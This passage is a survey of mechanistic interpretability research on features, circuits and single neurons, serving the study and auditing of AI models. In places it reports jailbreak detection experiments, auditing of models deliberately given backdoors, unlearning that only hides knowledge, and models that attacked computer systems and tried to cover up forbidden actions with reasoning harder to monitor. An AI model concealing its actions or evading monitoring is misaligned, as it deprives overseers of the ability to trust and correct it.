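Neurofibrils were real and reproducible, but Apáthy and Bethe were wrong to think that these threads conducted nerve impulses. Their stains made the threads stand out and left the rest of the cell pale, so more slides of the same kind could not have corrected the mistake. They needed to test a nerve fibre without the threads, because if it still conducted, the threads could not be the conductors.

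A sparse autoencoder likewise makes some directions stand out, so it needs a control in which the structure being tested for should be absent. The right control depends on the claim. A network with random weights can test whether a feature comes from training, but not whether the trained network computes with it, just as finding the threads in every healthy nerve cell could not show that they conduct. Researchers can only test whether the network computes with the features by looking at what it can still do with the features alone, or without them.

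### What the reconstruction loses

Many papers evaluate reconstruction as Bricken and colleagues did, by replacing the original activations with the reconstructed ones and measuring what percentage of the originals' benefit to the model's predictions remains. This percentage is called the "loss recovered".

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues in his *Shortform* that percentages of loss recovered are misleading. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2 to 13 when its activations are set to zero, but only to 3 when they are replaced with the dictionary's reconstructions. The dictionary has then recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91%. But a language model's loss falls slowly as training uses more computing power. If ten times more computing power lowers the loss by 0.5, a rise from 2 to 3 makes the model only as good as one trained with a hundredth of the computing power.

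By this measure, the best dictionary Bushnaq knew of was one with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. With it in place, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. He guessed that most dictionaries did no better, and many far worse. These estimates are rough because they depend on extrapolating how loss falls with computing power. They also concern a dictionary at a single layer. Describing a whole computation would require dictionaries at many layers, and their errors might add up.

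One reply to Bushnaq accepted the problem but argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it loses a lot, and that practical tasks are a better test. Bushnaq pointed out that good reconstruction proves little, because a dictionary made of the model's own neurons reconstructs the activations perfectly.

### Usefulness

In 2025, Smith and colleagues chose such a task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a classifier built from a few clear features to cope better with new jailbreaks than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations and can more easily pick up accidental patterns.

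Instead, the linear probe did better on the new data, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single feature could fit even the training examples well. About twenty features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap.

The features did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. While looking for features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by using punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe.

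Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They based this on their own experiment, other groups' failures to use features for removing knowledge or steering models, and known problems with the features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues had compared classifiers on many datasets and found that those built from features rarely outperformed the others. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group recalled that early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple baseline.

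Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders to study and edit models, objected that this kind of experiment tests the wrong thing, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not yield classifiers that work better on new data. He thinks a fairer test lets a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. The DeepMind team partly agreed, and said they had become less sure that an ideal dictionary should do better on such tests. But the objection doesn't apply to one of their results. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the originals, so the dictionary had lost useful information.

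Marks's preferred example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. He and his colleagues removed the features they judged to be about gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also works well. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Korznikov and colleagues' editing test gives further reason for caution, because softly fixed dictionaries did as well on it as ordinary ones. The test checks, for instance, whether one can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

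Some results are positive. Bricken and colleagues found that features had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse, and several groups have used features to find faults in datasets. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that recurred across many runs, and it performed about as well as an ordinary one on a standard set of tests. On this evidence, sparse autoencoders are most useful for suggesting what to investigate, and researchers then have to check each suggestion in another way.

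### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

The claim that networks represent features as directions has a weak form, which covers many properties, and a strong form, which covers everything the network uses. Proponents of the strong form usually also assume that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. Only the strong form implies that a large enough dictionary of features would describe the whole network, so that someone could check the network for safety by reading the dictionary.

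The evidence for the weak form is good. Removing features such as the one for Arabic script has the expected effect. DeepMind's negative result also gives it some support, because the linear probe found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The model may not use that direction, but the information is there in linear form.

Nobody has comparable evidence for the strong form. The failures of dictionaries do not refute it, since a better tool might find what autoencoders miss. But there are reasons to doubt it. A network's computation may require intermediate values, such as a count of steps, that match nothing in the text, and the network may be able to perform a task without storing the rule as a separate item.

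Bushnaq adds a case in which every feature is a direction and a single dictionary still fails. In the example, a model represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read only size, which they also use for houses. Either a dictionary of animals or a dictionary of attributes can reconstruct the activations, but summing the two reconstructions gives twice the right vector. The circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand features in the animal dictionary, and the circuit for elephants has connections to fifty in the attribute dictionary.

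A reader objected that the attributes are then the real units and an elephant is only a combination of them. Bushnaq replied that some combinations have circuits of their own, which are hard to recognise in a description that lists only attributes. The elephant example is invented, and he is guessing that such cases are common. If he is right, different circuits in the same layer can use different units, and researchers would have to find the circuits before deciding what the features are.

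## 2020 to 2026: circuits, curved surfaces and weights as candidate units

Olah and colleagues found the circuits in *Zoom In* by examining the weights between neurons in an image network. In language models, researchers more often change one part at a time and keep those that affect the output. Mueller and colleagues credit a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and others with popularizing this method. Vig's group scored both neurons and attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move their own information between tokens.

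### Finding a circuit

Researchers test a part by replacing its value. Mueller and colleagues list three common replacements: zero, the part's average value over many inputs, and its value on another input with a different right answer. The choice of replacement can determine which parts belong to the circuit.

In the toy model with neurons A and B, the output is A − B. On a French question, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. The table shows how far the output falls when one neuron's value changes.

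| Replacement value | Effect of replacing A | Effect of replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Its value on an English question | 1 | 0 |
| Its value on a French statement | 1 | 1 |
| Its average over the four texts | 0.75 | 0.25 |

B has no effect in the first two rows and as much effect as A in the third, and both results are correct. Swapping in values from a French statement tests why the model treats French questions differently from French statements, and part of the reason is that B is inactive on questions.

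Kevin Wang and colleagues used such replacements in 2022 to find a circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When the researchers set the other heads to average values, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names was still 87% of its original size.

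### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace a single output back through learned features. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict what an MLP layer adds to the stream from what it reads. They also held attention fixed as it had been on the text in question. One feature's direct effect on another is then a simple product:

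*effect of i on j = (activation of i) × (weight from i to j)*

The graph shows the largest of these effects and error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because someone could have predicted the new answer from the graph alone. But the researchers found the graphs informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

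Because attention is fixed, such a graph can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a case where this was the main question. The researchers gave the same model 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

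An attention head decides how much to attend to a token by multiplying a "query" vector from the current token by a "key" vector from the earlier one. Both vectors can be written as sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features:

*score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ wᵢⱼ*

Here *fᵢ* is the activation of a query feature, *gⱼ* is the activation of a key feature, and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of their interaction. If a refusal feature has activation 2, a harm feature has activation 3 and their interaction is −0.5, the pair lowers the score by 3. This divides the token's attention weight, relative to other tokens, by about 20.

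The researchers found that, in Claude, harm-detecting features interacted with a refusal feature to lower attention to the correct answer. When they pushed the refusal feature in the negative direction, accuracy rose to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. The feature therefore has a large effect on this behaviour, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it causes the whole drop in accuracy, because a negative push can do more than cancel a feature's normal effect.

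### When two circuits are the same

Researchers have no agreed test for whether two circuits are the same. Two circuits might count as the same if they contain the same parts, if they perform the same calculation even with different parts, or if they are active on the same inputs. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output, other heads took over the copying. These backup heads do little copying in the intact model, so it is unclear whether they belong to the same circuit.

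*Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a November 2026 essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius, began as an attempt to treat circuits as things that training selects, much as evolution selects organisms. The predictions changed a great deal with the exact definition of a circuit, and CarolusRenniusVitellius now thinks the definition is the hard part. The essay tentatively suggests looking for parts that training strengthens or weakens together. This would at least give a reason for grouping them that doesn't depend on whether a person finds the group meaningful.

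Any problem with a circuit's parts also affects the circuit. If a dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco, a circuit that uses the city can have eleven nodes for it instead of one. The connections are affected too. Suppose a later neuron reads the direction for F2 in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. It also receives 0.31 of F1 and −0.81 of F4, so F4 appears to inhibit it strongly. That connection exists only because five directions have to share two dimensions.

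Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect list of features would not remove them, because the features would still interact through a stream with too few dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights like a program would find these connections even though they never do anything.

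Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. They scored each connection on how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. Removing connections that don't help could leave a simpler circuit, but the circuit would then depend on the texts used for scoring, since a connection that is useless on one set of texts may matter on another.

### Circles and other curved surfaces

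Features are usually treated as directions, which suit properties that vary from less to more. The days of the week instead repeat in a cycle. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, represent the days in a circle and use it to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

No single direction can give a position on a circle, just as no single neuron in the motor cortex can give the direction of a movement. A sparse autoencoder could assign a separate feature to each day of the week, but a list of seven features would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line between days doesn't work well either. Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart, so the point halfway between them is at only 22% of the circle's radius, far from every day. In May 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company,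 published work on steering models along curved surfaces.

The clearest experiment on circles used a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it as an example of a network that solved a simple task in a way people would not expect. Instead of carrying digits, it placed each number on circles. On a circle that the numbers go round *k* times, the number *a* is at the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the score for a possible answer *c* is

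*cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)*

This is 1 when *c* is the right remainder, but with *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With *k* = 40 that answer scores −0.61, but some other wrong answer comes close to 1. The network combined five circles with different values of *k*, so that only the right answer scored well on all of them. Removing any one of the five made its predictions worse, but removing the other frequencies did not.

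In this network, the useful unit is a circle, which takes two directions to describe. This contradicts the simpler view that each direction has an independent meaning, but it is consistent with the view that features are directions if a feature can have more than one dimension.

### Regions in which a network is linear

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposed using polytopes as units. These are regions within which no neuron in a ReLU layer switches on or off, so the layer computes a weighted sum plus a constant.

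In the toy model, let *x* be the stream number for French and *y* the one for questions, and let both take any value. Neuron A is on when *x* + *y* is above 1, and B is on when *x* is greater than *y*. These two boundaries divide the plane into four regions:

| Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | x + y − 1 |
| B only | y − x |
| A and B | 2y − 1 |

A stronger "French" signal raises the output in the second region, lowers it in the third and has no effect in the fourth, so one needs to know the region to predict the direction's effect. The output also depends on the vector's length. A French question, at (1, 1), gives an output of 1, but (0.5, 0.5), which has the same direction, gives 0 because A has switched off.

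"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" found that groups of nearby activation vectors in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 tended to have one meaning, even where single directions had several. This evidence has the same weakness as the 2013 test of random directions, because similar inputs usually have similar activation vectors. Every ReLU network also has polytopes, even an untrained one, so their existence does not show that they are good units for explanation.

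Transformers pose a further difficulty, because they rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. A network would be hard to train if rescaling could move a vector into a region with a different meaning, which is a reason to expect transformers to rely on directions. The two accounts agree when every boundary passes through the origin, as B's does, because rescaling then never moves a vector across a boundary.

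Polytopes are also hard to combine, because there is no obvious way to add two of them as one can add a direction for "sunny" to a direction for "duck". A large layer has far too many polytopes for anyone to describe them all. The polytope account is right that a direction's effect depends on the network's current activations, but nobody has turned it into a usable list of parts.

### Splitting the weights

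All of these units describe activations. Goodfire argues that reading a model's activations alone doesn't explain the computation that produced them, and that researchers should also take apart the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes this approach, called parameter decomposition, as writing a network's weights as a sum of parts, of which the network uses only a few at a time.

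The parts have to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be simple. In the 2025 method, a part is simple if it reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network estimates each part's importance *g* for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the part by

*m = g + (1 − g)r*

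where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays in full, but one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount. If the output changes, the estimates were wrong, and training corrects them.

The toy model shows how this favours one division over another. The weights into A and B form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each stream number. One can split the table into its two rows or into its "French" and "question" columns, and either pair adds up to the whole. On a French question, the model needs only A's row but both columns. On a French statement it needs one part under either division, and on English text it needs none. Across these three cases, the model needs two parts in total when the table is split into rows and three when it is split into columns, so the method would choose the neurons over the stream features here, though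 it might not in another network.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method recovered the mechanisms of toy models better than an earlier version had. It also needed less compute and was less sensitive to its settings. The toy models were still small networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) applied a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to an entire small language model. Earlier work had decomposed only parts of a larger model. The new version searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant parts instead of shrinking them at random.

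Suppose a network has 100 unimportant parts, half of which raise the output by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by 0.1 each. Removing all of them changes nothing, because their effects cancel out. Shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by about 0.3, and removing only the 50 that raise it lowers the output by 5. The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once, so a circuit may pass because of this kind of cancellation. The researchers say in their LessWrong announcement that their results cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

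The method also splits attention layers, which sparse autoencoders and transcoders have handled poorly. The researchers have built attribution graphs whose nodes are pieces of weights. They think the approach is more or less ready for models people care about, but as of October 2026 their largest complete example was still the small language model.

The method separates parts by when the network needs them, which is a weakness when deciding what counts as one circuit. A comment on the announcement concedes that it may not separate two circuits that are active on almost all text, and that two circuits always used together are even harder to separate. Requiring each part to be simple is also a choice. Arithmetic on a circle takes at least two directions, so a method that looks for single directions will split it up, and researchers then have to decide which pieces belong together.

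### Units that depend on the question

Mueller and colleagues suggest choosing the unit according to what one wants to explain. They call anything that carries the influence of an input to an output a mediator, whether it is a neuron, a direction, a group of neurons or a whole layer. Whole layers, for example, are quick to test, but researchers learn little from them about how a computation works.

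Suppose a model refuses a request that mentions a demographic group. If a concept of toxicity mediates the refusal, the model will probably behave sensibly on new requests, but if the mere mention of the group does, it will refuse harmless ones. Telling these explanations apart requires a unit that separates toxicity from mention of the group, though finding which layer determines the refusal does not.

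Once a researcher has fixed the input, the replacement value and the output, the effect of a part is a fact about the network, not a matter of taste. Which of these facts are worth collecting depends on the question.

Others expect to find natural divisions or explanations in the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints", which assumes that it has some. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that we can therefore define how well an explanation fits a model. The two views are compatible up to a point, because a network could contain several correct explanations at different levels. They conflict only if a single division is supposed to be best for every purpose, and no candidate so far has come close to that.

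Two large research teams no longer mainly aim to divide models completely into units. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months and to describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

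Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things. Reading the model's written reasoning may no longer be enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

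These are good reasons to want results soon, whether or not a full decomposition is possible. An investigator who wants to know whether a model believed it was in a simulation needs a reliable measure of that belief, but doesn't need a list of every part that produced it. However, a measure that works in familiar cases may fail in a new one, and it is hard to know when without understanding the underlying mechanism.

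### Golgi's groups

Golgi's diffuse network does not exist in the form he described, but his claim that nerve cells act in groups is better supported. Neurons in the motor cortex jointly indicate the direction of a movement, and no single coordinate of the circle in Nanda's network has meaning on its own.

But joint action by neurons does not support Golgi's view that there are no separate paths to single cells. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, which is 5.5 higher than the score of the next answer. Removing any one neuron leaves the model's answer unchanged, while removing six makes it wrong. The answer depends on the group, but each neuron still makes a separate, measurable contribution.

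Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied how language models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

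## 2026: the return to single neurons

Most researchers who traced circuits in language models used learned features because they assumed a circuit of neurons would be too large to read. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce tested this assumption. They found that the way people had compared neurons with features had made neurons look worse than they were.

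### January: circuits made of neurons

The test was a simple one of grammar. After "The parents", the open model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers used 300 such pairs to estimate how much each unit affects the choice. They kept the units with the largest effects as the circuit, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference remained on 40 new pairs:

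*faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with nothing) / (lead in the full model − lead with nothing)*

The lead is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's. Suppose it is 4 in the full model and 0 with "nothing", meaning that every unit is set to its average. A circuit that produces a lead of 3.6 alone then has a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also removed only the circuit, which should make the lead disappear.

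Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual procedure. One was to use the activations of the neurons themselves. Earlier studies had compared learned features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the stream. In the toy model, that would mean studying the three stream numbers instead of neurons A and B. The output has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect compact circuits from its coordinates. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

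That still left neurons slightly behind features. The second change was a better way to estimate a unit's effect. The usual method moves a unit gradually from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the output's sensitivity along the way. The new method, RelP, replaces each non-linear step with a fixed multiplier that gives the same result on that sentence, then multiplies the unit's change by the sensitivity of this simplified model. With RelP, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the gap between neurons and features closed.

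This result applies to particular dictionaries trained by another group, and better ones might produce smaller circuits. It also concerns the number of units, not whether anyone can understand them. Arora and colleagues tested that separately by repeating the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with learned features in a different model. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer in the way its description suggested. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could usually change the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

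The result for the single neuron is more convincing than the result for the 23, which the researchers chose by hand because they had clear descriptions. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem, because the grammar task required about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

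### October: the old examples again

Cammarata's essay reached a much wider audience. He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread the best-known examples in *Zoom In*, but he calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

The most important example was the circuit in which the network seemed to store a car signal among dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, so the circuit is no longer evidence of superposition. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published case.

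He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*. If so, a plain V should excite the neuron, and a car photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. The explanation also has to account for cat legs, which excited the same neuron in 2020.

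Cammarata's broadest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image network. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data but added architectural changes developed since then that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If lack of room forced networks to store unrelated things together, many of these neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead.

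This is good evidence that crowding did not cause the mess in InceptionV1's last layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more rare and unrelated facts than an image classifier does.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, rather than superposition. During training, a neuron first responds to one thing, then also to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two seemingly unrelated things in it, but each step in its development makes sense.

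Superposition and recursive generalization differ on which things should share a neuron. Under superposition, they mainly need to occur together rarely, so "do it yourself" could share a neuron with something as unrelated as chess notation. If recursive generalization is right, a chain of related things should connect the things that share a neuron.

A determined person can find a chain between almost any two things, but the history of training provides a stricter test, because the middle links should appear in the right order. For example, "diy" should come after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he could not watch neurons develop during training when he first had the idea in 2021, and that the pattern now holds wherever he has looked.

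Even if he is right, the neuron still responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", and anyone who uses it as a detector has to allow for that. But the mixture would be less arbitrary, so a researcher who knows some of what a neuron responds to would have a better chance of guessing the rest.

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata gives a rough estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He counts the positive and negative poles of each neuron separately. About 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

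He acknowledges how much these figures depend on choices, most importantly how weak a response one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. One can count each of these neurons as representing one concept or several.

A bigger concern is that a neuron's strong activations can appear to reflect a single feature even when there is superposition, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. So a high share of neurons with one main function is not by itself evidence against superposition. The re-examined car circuit and the retrained image networks are better evidence of whether superposition occurs.

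### Neurons inside the learned dictionaries

Also in October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what learned features consist of in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They studied transcoders, the learned replacements for MLP layers that Anthropic used in its attribution graphs. A transcoder feature reads one direction from the stream and writes another, and a neuron in a modern model does roughly the same when it is strongly active. They called a feature a neuron feature if both its directions closely matched those of a single neuron.

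In 13 published transcoders, neuron features made up a small part of each dictionary but about half of the feature activations in the later layers. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, they accounted for 82.8% of activations in those layers. They were rare in early layers.

This helps explain why dictionaries differ between random starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting values. With about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, but slightly under half of the recurring features matched a neuron. Many of the features that did not recur had barely moved from their random starting directions.

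Dictionaries still did some things better than single neurons. The researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, testing 1,500 of them. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. When they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each were active. A transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that responded cleanly to red. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself uses these additional features, but the red example suggests that it sometimes uses a combination of neurons where no single neuron has the meaning.

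### 10 November: three tests on one model

Three weeks after the magazine's report, Goodfire published the technical study that Cammarata had promised. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, first listed three ways neurons could be a bad unit. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might react strongly to too many different things, or people might be unable to describe them well enough to predict what they do. The researchers tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

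This model is a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active neurons in every layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

By Bushnaq's measure, if the loss was 2 before pruning, the pruned model is as good as one trained with about three-quarters of the computing power, compared with about a tenth for the best GPT-4 dictionary. The comparison is loose, because the neurons left after pruning are exact copies of part of the network, while a dictionary has to reconstruct everything. But it suggests that pruning does little harm to performance on average.

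For the second test, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron on a given text and which later ones used its output. They grouped the texts by these small circuits and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, but found that the number of roles was small.

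AI agents then experimented with each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The task was easy because the passages that made the neuron fire were compared with random text. Such a test might not show whether a neuron fires for Colorado or for mountain states in general. Even a low error rate would also produce many false alarms for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real case.

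The simulation test is stricter. The researchers removed a neuron, which worsened the network's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation would undo 0.08 of that, the description would undo about 0.058. The test measures how well the description captures the neuron's contribution to the network's predictions, at least where the neuron is strongly active.

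The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. I find this the most persuasive of the description tests, because a description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to help the agents write stronger ones.

### 23 November: judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done the most to replace neurons with learned features. Shone and Dunlap propose looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They use a tool called the J-lens to interpret the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and check the interpretation by switching the neuron off.

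One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on a question about the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a textbook case of a neuron with unrelated meanings, but its output has a single function, which is to add "John", the name shared by the program (John the Ripper) and the Gospel. An earlier automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

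Counting by outputs is helpful for explaining the model's next word, but less helpful for identifying what the input text is about. For example, a monitor that used this neuron to detect password cracking would raise false alarms on text about Bible study.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a researcher doesn't have to interpret the same vector again at every layer.

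In a second paper, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked suitable neurons from their descriptions, their strongest examples and their effects on the output, with no further training:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Usually better than searching for keywords or similar text, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
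| Steering the model's behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Finding hidden behaviour in a retrained model | Neurons helped an auditor find it |
| Checking whether a model has "unlearned" hazardous knowledge | Most methods seemed to hide the knowledge, not remove it |

The first result resembles DeepMind's finding that a simple trained classifier outperformed sparse autoencoders. But neurons, unlike sparse autoencoder features, can be used without first training a dictionary.

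The auditing result is more distinctive. When a company trains an existing model further, each neuron keeps its place, so an auditor can compare it directly with its original. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had deliberately given faults. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Others had become broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The further training mostly reused functions that neurons already had.

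### The objections

Early critics objected mainly to the scale of Cammarata's claims. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had commented on a draft of Arora and colleagues' paper, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team had already given up on full reverse-engineering, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall prospects for interpretability.

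Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said his news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's first point was fair in October but is less fair after the November experiments. Hilton's objection still holds. Even with a correct label for every neuron, we might still not know why the model gave a particular answer, because that depends on how thousands of neurons and the attention layers work together. For this reason, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

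Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes it more important that people at Transluce and in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached some similar conclusions.

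In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but objects to its choice of texts, because safety researchers most need explanations for unusual situations. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, strings known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, jailbreaks, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes, as a sensible minimum standard, that we should learn more from an explanation of the neurons than from reading the prompt. Tigges and colleagues' synthetic texts go a little beyond ordinary data, but they show only that a neuron can fire more strongly, not that its description holds in a new kind of situation.

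### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of ordinary, "dense" models, without experts, the share of neurons fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

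| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
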